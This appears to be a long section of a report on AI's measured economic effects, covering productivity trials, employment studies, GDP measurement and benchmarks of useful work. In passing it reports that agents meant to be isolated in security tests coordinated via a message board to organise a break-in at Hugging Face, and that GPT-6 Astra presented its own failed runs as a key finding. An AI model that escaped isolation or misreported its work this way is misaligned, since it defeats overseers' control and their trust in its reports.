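The tipping point comes well before that. In one scenario, a person and a copy of the AI cost the same, and AI skills stay at 4. By the paper's formula, human teams produce 13.8 units per person, while an AI firm produces 12.2 per copy when its coordination is 0.80 and 13.7 when it is 0.85. Just above 0.85, AI firms become cheaper, the human firms close, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. A gain of about 12% in output per copy is enough because the AI firms compete with human firms and don't have to fit into them. When AI works inside mixed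 firms instead and its skills improve gradually, people in the same model lose their jobs gradually.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios with invented numbers, not forecasts, but they offer evidence that poor coordination limits AI systems now. In one set of tests they cite, systems of several AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because the agents pursued conflicting aims, lost information when handing over work, or failed to check it properly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Poor coordination could explain why large gains in capability have changed the economy so little, without assuming that firms are slow.

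The two explanations call for different measurements. If slow reorganisation is the cause, surveys of how firms work should show change before the growth figures do. If coordination is the cause, employment in human firms could look healthy until shortly before they closed, and the warning would come from tests of groups of agents, whereas most benchmarks test one agent at a time. In July 2026, during security tests, roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another set up a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised a 700-agent break-in at Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. But it is also evidence that hundreds of agents can already organise themselves around a common goal.

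## What economic statistics show so far and what they miss

The economic effects of AI measured so far are largest for single tasks, smaller for whole firms, and barely visible in national figures. Bottlenecks and slow reorganisation explain some of this pattern. The rest comes from the statistics, which leave out some kinds of gain and don't separate AI's effects from those of interest rates, tariffs and ordinary hiring cycles.

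### Trials of worker productivity

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, with ranges from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second.

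METR considers these newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made that worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and does nothing for the rest. If the programmer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no effect. As AI becomes more helpful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so trials of this kind will probably become less informative.

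Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median estimates were that AI tools made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing down programmers in METR's first trial, even though they expected it to help. The survey's respondents were a different group and may have been right about their own work. But METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

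A method that METR piloted in November doesn't require anybody to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave each participant eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models help people more, at least on this task, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

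### From code to finished software

Faster coding does not guarantee that a firm produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records of 300 million work events at about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, they could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at firms that had not.

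Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. The number of work items the firms finished rose too little to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code was held up in review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. Chen and Stratton found no sign that each finished item had become bigger.

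This is the drafting and checking problem from the previous section, now seen in real firms. A trial that timed only writing code would have found a large gain that customers barely noticed. The result may not last, because firms could also use AI to review code, and the records end before the newest agents appeared.

Employment did not change significantly either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a fairly serious loss of engineering jobs could have gone undetected.

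### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data throughout the period. The study divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

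Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. Almost half of that gap is growth the exposed occupations missed, so it does not mean that 19% of their young workers lost their jobs. The same gap was 15% in July 2025.

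Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it for assistance. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study finds no sign of mass displacement.

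The researchers present these patterns without claiming to prove that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed occupations had also begun to diverge from others in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The sample overrepresents large firms, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in the government's monthly household survey. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. In the summer of 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people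 who had no degree. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. Fairlie and Wu also studied all recent graduates, including nurses and others whose work AI affects less. Their survey is much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a moderate effect. The results suggest that AI may be changing which first jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

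### Two Danish studies

Denmark has unusually good data because researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of everybody's pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked answers from 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported benefits and new tasks, such as checking what AI had written. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

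A later study did find an effect on jobs. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its prior trend. Two years after adoption, employment at these firms had fallen 6% further below trend than at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the difference was 11%. All of it came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. At these smaller firms, employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below in others. Wages did not change.

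Timing probably explains part of the contrast, since the first study's records stop a year earlier. The two studies also measure different things. If a small firm decides not to replace an assistant who leaves, the remaining staff earn the same as before, and the person it would have hired does not appear in its records. Earnings are therefore a poor early indicator if firms adjust mainly through hiring.

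Bonin and colleagues find that the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect total Danish employment. So a national figure can stay flat even while AI has a sizeable effect on the firms that use it.

### Adoption and national productivity

Adoption surveys help explain the small totals. Carollo and colleagues report that use is growing rapidly among American firms and consumers, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A yes-or-no question about adoption can't distinguish light use from heavy use, because a firm where one accountant uses AI gives the same answer as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around it.

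Furman divided firms into three groups when he spoke to 冯 in July 2026. Most have not yet used AI much. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited from it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. These are rough impressions rather than survey results, but they show how an average can hide large differences between firms. If 10% of equally large firms became 20% more productive, another 20% became 5% less productive, and the rest did not change, average productivity would rise by only 1%.

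Furman's estimate for the whole country is even smaller. American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and he thinks AI may have contributed around half a percentage point of that. Narayanan's calculation in the previous section, based on the share of working hours in which people use AI, gave a range of 0.125 to 0.875 points. Furman's figure falls within that range, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods are different.

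Others see an even smaller effect. Mihov told 冯 that none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP was falling in 2026. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. An effect of half a point over six years would be very hard to detect, because statisticians revise the figures and they move by more than that in an ordinary year. The national figures are good evidence that a boom hasn't happened yet, but they can't distinguish a small contribution from none.

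### Building AI and using it

Furman's estimate that data centres have raised American GDP by about 0.3% covers only the building of AI. He added the extra spending on data centres and their equipment since mid-2024 to FRB/US, a model of the economy used by the Federal Reserve's staff, and calculated how much larger the economy was as a result.

Because GDP excludes imports, statisticians count an imported machine as investment and then subtract the same amount. Furman assumes companies import 75% of what they buy for the buildout. The share is close to 90% for computers but about 10% for construction. Trade data suggest the overall share may be higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller. The buildout also puts upward pressure on interest rates, which discourages housebuilding and other investment.

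Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the AI buildout, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for around two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's launch. Furman estimates that the buildout and the stock market boom have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

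*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a much more dramatic estimate, Furman's calculation that the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation removes the technology investment from GDP but keeps the deduction for imported equipment. If a company imports a $100 server, GDP does not change, but taking out only the investment makes the rest of the economy look $100 smaller. The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the buildout, such as lower interest rates and more housebuilding. The 2026 estimate deals with both problems, so it is a better guide to how much the economy depends on the buildout.

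The 0.3% estimate comes from a single model, FRB/US. Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because it captures offsetting effects in the economy and partly because its assumptions come from calmer times. The true effect could be somewhat larger.

The estimate can't show whether AI is useful, because Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation. Building AI and using it may also push unemployment in opposite directions. Construction and rising share prices create jobs now, while firms that use AI may hire fewer people. These effects could offset each other and leave the unemployment rate steady, and a stock market crash could end the job gains without making any model less capable.

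### The Takeoff Tracker

Some economists look for early signs of a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing would make growth accelerate without limit. In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the economy was approaching one and concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, which updates three of these tests every month.

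| Nordhaus's test | Does the tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Capital can easily replace labour | No, because timely estimates are hard to make and interpret |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No, because the ratio could rise early in a takeoff and fall later |
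| More productivity growth is missing from the standard accounts | No, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

The lab's 12 indicators also include the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so it would take higher rates to persuade them to. Another indicator is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the product's whole supply chain. At 100%, the chain would use no human labour, even to make the machines.

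To judge whether a reading is unusual, the lab fits a straight trend line to each indicator, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from the line. It then simulates thousands of paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations continued. If the indicator's average over the past year is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of takeoff. An average higher than 80% to 95% of them is mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% is contradictory.

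These rules determine how many of the 12 indicators would fall in each category by chance, and the last column compares that number with the mid-2026 readings.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators in mid-2026 | Number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation | 3 | 1.8 |
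| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity and TFP; real interest rates; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest industry; energy consumption | 7 | 7.2 |
| Contradictory | None | 0 | 2.4 |

The readings lean slightly towards takeoff, but the lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of one. The lean is weaker than it looks, because both indicators with strong evidence continue upward trends that began long before generative AI. They score highly because the lab assumed in its simulations that those trends stopped in 2010. It chose this rule since it regards a persistent trend towards capital as evidence in its own right. Several of the 12 indicators also overlap, so they aren't all separate pieces of evidence.

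The three growth indicators matter most for Nadella's criterion, and all are neutral. The tracker excludes more speculative leading indicators by design, so it is better suited to confirming a takeoff than to warning of one.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it can completely miss the gain from a free service. Suppose a family pays an accountant $200 a year to prepare its tax return, then does the job just as well with a free chatbot. GDP falls by $200. If the family spends the money on restaurant meals instead, GDP returns to its old level, although the family now has both the tax return and the meals.

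Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. If a doctor with an AI assistant catches more tumours but charges the same fee, statisticians will record no growth unless they have separate evidence that the service has improved. They can adjust the price of a laptop for its speed and memory, but adjusting the price of medical or legal advice for its quality is much harder.

The accounts include goods whose prices collapse, but the growth they record depends heavily on which prices statisticians use. Suppose an economy spends $1,000, including $10 on translation. AI then cuts the price of translation by 99%, people use ten times as much of it, and nothing else changes. At the old prices, the new amount of translation is worth $100. At the new prices, it is worth $1, and the old amount would have cost 10 cents.

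| Prices used | Value of old quantities | Value of new quantities | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $1,000 | $1,090 | 9% |
| New | $990.10 | $991 | 0.09% |
| Geometric mean of the two | | | about 4.4% |

The first answer is too high because it values every extra page at a price people had refused to pay, and the second is too low because it values even the most important contract at the new price of almost nothing. American statisticians use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two growth factors: √(1.09 × 1.0009) ≈ 1.044.

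Measured growth also depends on how quickly the price falls, because statisticians calculate growth over short periods and link the results. If the same fall in price took ten years, with use doubling every time the price dropped by three-quarters, the linked growth would total only about 0.9%. By the time people were translating the most, translation would be too small a share of spending to add much to growth. Total spending would have dropped from $1,000 to $991, so someone who looked only at spending would conclude that AI had shrunk the economy.

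GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to measure some of what GDP misses. Economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a month, and sometimes carry out the deal with a few of them so that the answers have consequences. If 100 million people would each need $20 to give up a free chatbot for a month, its benefit to them is $24 billion a year.

GDP-B is only a partial remedy. People find it hard to put a price on something they have never paid for, and a survey about a chatbot would miss what firms gain from AI. It also measures only the value to the user, so it would not deduct harm to others. Still, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use GDP-B to add Nordhaus's missing test to the Takeoff Tracker. That would help show whether growth is low because AI is doing little or because the accounts miss much of what it does.

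### Other causes of the same changes

Even perfect statistics would not show what caused a change. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and higher rates also discourage hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old, which they consider implausibly fast if AI was the main cause. Both work for Google's economics team, and they blame the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Google has an interest in that conclusion, but their objection about timing is a good one.

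Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly accept this argument. When they controlled for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they doubt that interest rates explain the whole pattern, because occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Their data on this do not separate young workers from older ones, who may be in less sensitive jobs. Stronger evidence is that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for the decline since 2024 than for the decline in 2023.

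Hiring also rises and falls for reasons other than AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compared five possible causes of young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025. A general fall in job openings explained the most. Demand for AI-related jobs explained a smaller but meaningful share, particularly for new graduates. Mihov says technology companies that attribute layoffs to AI hired too many people during and after the pandemic and are using AI as an excuse.

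Tariffs also make AI's economic effects harder to isolate. The United States raised tariffs in 2025 and 2026, just as firms were adopting coding agents. A tariff can reduce a manufacturer's output and hiring even if AI has no effect on either. Furman simulates the tariffs separately from the data centres, but says that models with more detail on trade may be better for studying the tariffs.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't removes many of these problems, since interest rates and tariffs affect both. But firms choose whether to adopt, so a small company that already plans to shrink may buy AI to manage with fewer people. AI would then appear to have caused the cuts. Bonin and colleagues compare each firm with its own earlier path. This accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for a plan the owner made in the year of adoption.

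Their results also suggest that studies relying on exposure to AI can overstate its effect on jobs. Danish industries with high exposure lost jobs, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of the decline to firms' adoption of AI.

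## Whether test scores predict useful work

Economic statistics mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates and tariffs. Testers have tried to address this problem with economic benchmarks, which are meant to combine the capability and economic views of progress. They keep most of the speed and control of other tests, but a good score should mean that a model can do something an employer would pay for.

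The two best-known tests of useful work, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, appeared about a month apart in autumn 2025. The best model came close to matching human experts on GDPval, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed more than 97% of the time.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, mostly desk jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP and favoured the occupations with the largest total pay in each. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which take a person four to seven hours on average. Other experts did the same tasks, and a third group compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was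 which.

In OpenAI's first GDPval results, graders judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now reports GDPval results as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another instead of against people.

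The Remote Labor Index comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in 23 fields including game development, product design and architecture. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. It would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 the freelancers earned. The projects it completed averaged less than $300, compared with $600 for the full set. The agents tested were from 2025, so the scores don't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

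The results differ so much partly because the two tests define success differently. A GDPval task usually ends in one document, such as a legal brief, and a tie with the expert counts in the model's favour. A freelance project may need many files that all work together. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent does each part acceptably 70% of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project is acceptable only 2.8% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). The same agent could therefore score close to expert level on GDPval and close to zero on freelance projects.

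GDPval favours writing and analysis, which language models do well, while much freelance work is visual. Poor quality accounted for 45.6% of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, and incomplete or malformed work for another 35.7%. An agent that leaves out one file may have done most of the job, but the client still can't use the work.

### Which jobs to put in the test

Agents' Last Exam, from 2026, is a newer benchmark that tries to cover a wide range of professional work. Kan and colleagues, who make the rival GDPx, group it with GDPval and criticise both for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They point out that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. This is a good argument for choosing fields differently when comparing the most expensive models, but leaving out the unpromising fields would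 bias upwards any estimate of how much of the economy AI could affect.

Covering many kinds of work is expensive if people write the tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the expert time for GDPval cost about $700,000, based on 1,320 tasks at seven hours each and $75 an hour. Wan and colleagues spent under $1,000 on a substitute. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write requests that such a worker might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests, and another language model judged each answer against one from a fixed reference model.

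For the 43 GDPval occupations that could be matched to these low-cost occupation tests, the ranking of models on the tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ranking on GDPval, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a list of ten models, a correlation of 0.67 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places. In most comparisons, the occupation tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

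So a test is more informative about a job if its questions come from that job, even when they are short and artificial. But GDPval is itself a test, and predicting its scores is not the same as predicting useful work. The ten models also ranged from small, cheap ones to OpenAI's o3, and models that far apart are easier to rank than two close rivals. The judge is another weakness. On a related set of tests built from real chatbot requests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came first in 35 of the 37 cases with a clear winner, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either it was unusually good at everyday work or the judge favored its writing style.

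Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time chatbots could save by having a language model go through each task step by step. For a restaurant host handling reservations, an older method that scored the task as a whole estimated a saving of 80–100%. The step-by-step estimate was 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems can't manage the waiting list or ring customers. Even by this method, workers in 47% of American occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on half or more of their tasks. Yet 79% of the tasks with savings that large had little or no recorded use of Claude. Some of those workers may use other chatbots, and the savings are simulated, but the gap between potential savings and recorded use is large enough to show why a good test of ability can still be a poor predictor of economic impact.

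### Whether economic benchmarks measure something different

If the same models top every benchmark, an economic benchmark may add little information to the others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined this using scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026 for 421 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts twice). Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic: two tests of multi-step tool use, a test of work at a computer's command line, and GDPval. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores.

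Zhu ran two kinds of test. The first, a factor analysis, looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together more than a model's general level would explain. The strongest pattern in the scores measured 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79. The second measured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, there was one general factor and no separate economic one.

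In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information wasn't specifically about paid work.

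These results are compatible because a single score captures most of the difference between good and bad models, and a few more scores add a little. Zhu kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the analysis did not test whether mathematics and science scores alone would predict as well. All the data came from the leaderboard, so the analysis also did not measure how useful a model is to an actual employer.

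Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. A ranking that includes models from different years is therefore largely a ranking by age, and it will look consistent across almost any set of tests. Choosing between two models released in the same month is harder for a buyer, because the order of the top models depends on whose work is in the test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the ECI. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they thought it was bad at software engineering, while Hong scored GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work.

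### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI's February essay argues that even a benchmark as realistic as GDPval is a weak leading indicator of automation. GDPval's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are clean and have a clear end. Models soon reached the human standard on it, but AI's economic effects were still muted.

The second part of this argument is weaker than the first, because GPT-5.2 had been out for only about two months when the essay appeared. If reorganisation takes years, the economy would have looked the same in February even if GDPval were an excellent indicator. Models that match experts on GDPval but fail at ordinary work would be better evidence against it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for such cases.

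Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own organisation:

- Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
- Write a newsletter article from survey results. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start again.
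- Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site and then made up the footnotes.

He gave each task a 5–10% chance of being doable by AI by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. The copying task, which is mostly drudgery for a person, was one of the hardest for AI because it involved working through a screen. Ho cites a finding that time horizons for such visual work are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes. Agents have since improved at this kind of work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes a task.

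By October, Epoch AI had turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation with five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the output against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. A high score can also come from the easy items on the marking list. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried out a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

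In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, which was still below the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them risky judges for the cheap benchmarks that rely on them.

One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and its staff may be hard to please about their own charts and prose. The average score will also tend to understate progress over time. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI drops every task that AI masters, the score can stay at 65% while staff hand more and more work to AI. Also reporting the number of dropped tasks would be useful, and would come closer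 to measuring economic impact.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI can observe far more work than Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates by the time a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
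|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months. In October, they ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

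This is real work with real deadlines, which no benchmark can offer, but it lacks a benchmark's controls. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and they will probably choose harder ones as their trust grows. The success rate could then stall even as the agents improved. The human times are also estimates. Missing outcomes can distort the rates as well. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

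### Naam's comparison

Naam bases his criticism of extrapolated time horizons on in-house data from OpenAI and Google. Forecasters sometimes use a model's ECI score to estimate the time horizon METR would measure. Naam estimated the horizon at an 80% success rate this way and divided it by the horizon in each company's own data. For the same models, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model from any company on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* gave ratios of 111 and 114.

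Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios implies that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the first number. Put each band at its middle on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fit the kind of curve METR uses. For October this gives

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.46 × log₂(t/2.2)))

where *t* is the human time in hours.

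| Task length implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Sixteen minutes is close to Naam's 12, and it would lower his ratio of 133 to about 100. The check is crude because it extends a curve from two bands to much shorter tasks. Rounding in the percentages alone could put the October figure between 12 and 21 minutes. The check still supports the order of magnitude of Naam's estimate.

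The same table supports part of Naam's claim that the gap is growing. The estimated task length at 80% success hardly changed between March and October, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true length might have. The length at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is still fast but slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest tests. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for an employer who wants dependable work, but it also makes the contrast look starker than 50% would.

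One of the three objections he considers is that the ECI is the wrong index because it wasn't designed to measure task length. The objection has some merit. If the working week reported from METR's November tests is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would probably be ten hours or less, because METR's 80% horizons are usually no more than a quarter as long. Ten hours is well short of the 26.7 hours converted from the ECI, and it reduces the ratio to OpenAI's 16 minutes to about 37.

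Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little Anthropic data to compare, and he complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its research. Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's tasks suggests this is possible. But a lead like that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare models from the same company.

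The third objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, nobody could succeed on more than 85%, and an 80% success rate would be close to the maximum. Excluding those tasks raises the October task length at 80% success from 16 minutes to 33. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Benchmarks have few impossible tasks because their makers check that somebody can solve them.

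The two sides also time people differently. METR times newcomers to a project, while a task at OpenAI would normally go to somebody who knows the code. If the insider is four times as fast, a two-hour task at OpenAI would count as eight hours at METR. If 15% of tasks are also impossible, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 5. Naam is therefore probably right that extrapolated horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in a company, but the data are consistent with any gap from severalfold to a hundredfold. OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by timing newcomers on a sample of its own tasks.

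### Testing people and AI together

All these success rates describe AI working alone or nearly alone, but most people who use AI at work check the result and fix it. Ho proposes that economists, lawyers and others each pick three tasks they do regularly, spend a little time trying them with AI, and record where it gets stuck. Repeating this with new models would show progress on work that no benchmark covers. His article-writing task included two rounds of human comments, so it measured whether AI could succeed with the kind of help a junior colleague gets.

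Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, tried something similar on a larger scale, running real client jobs through AI agents and publishing the results as the Human+Agent Productivity Index. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* argues that the most useful result is the cost of getting the agents to finish, rather than which jobs they finished. It also describes the jobs as the kind most favourable to automation, so results on harder work could be worse.

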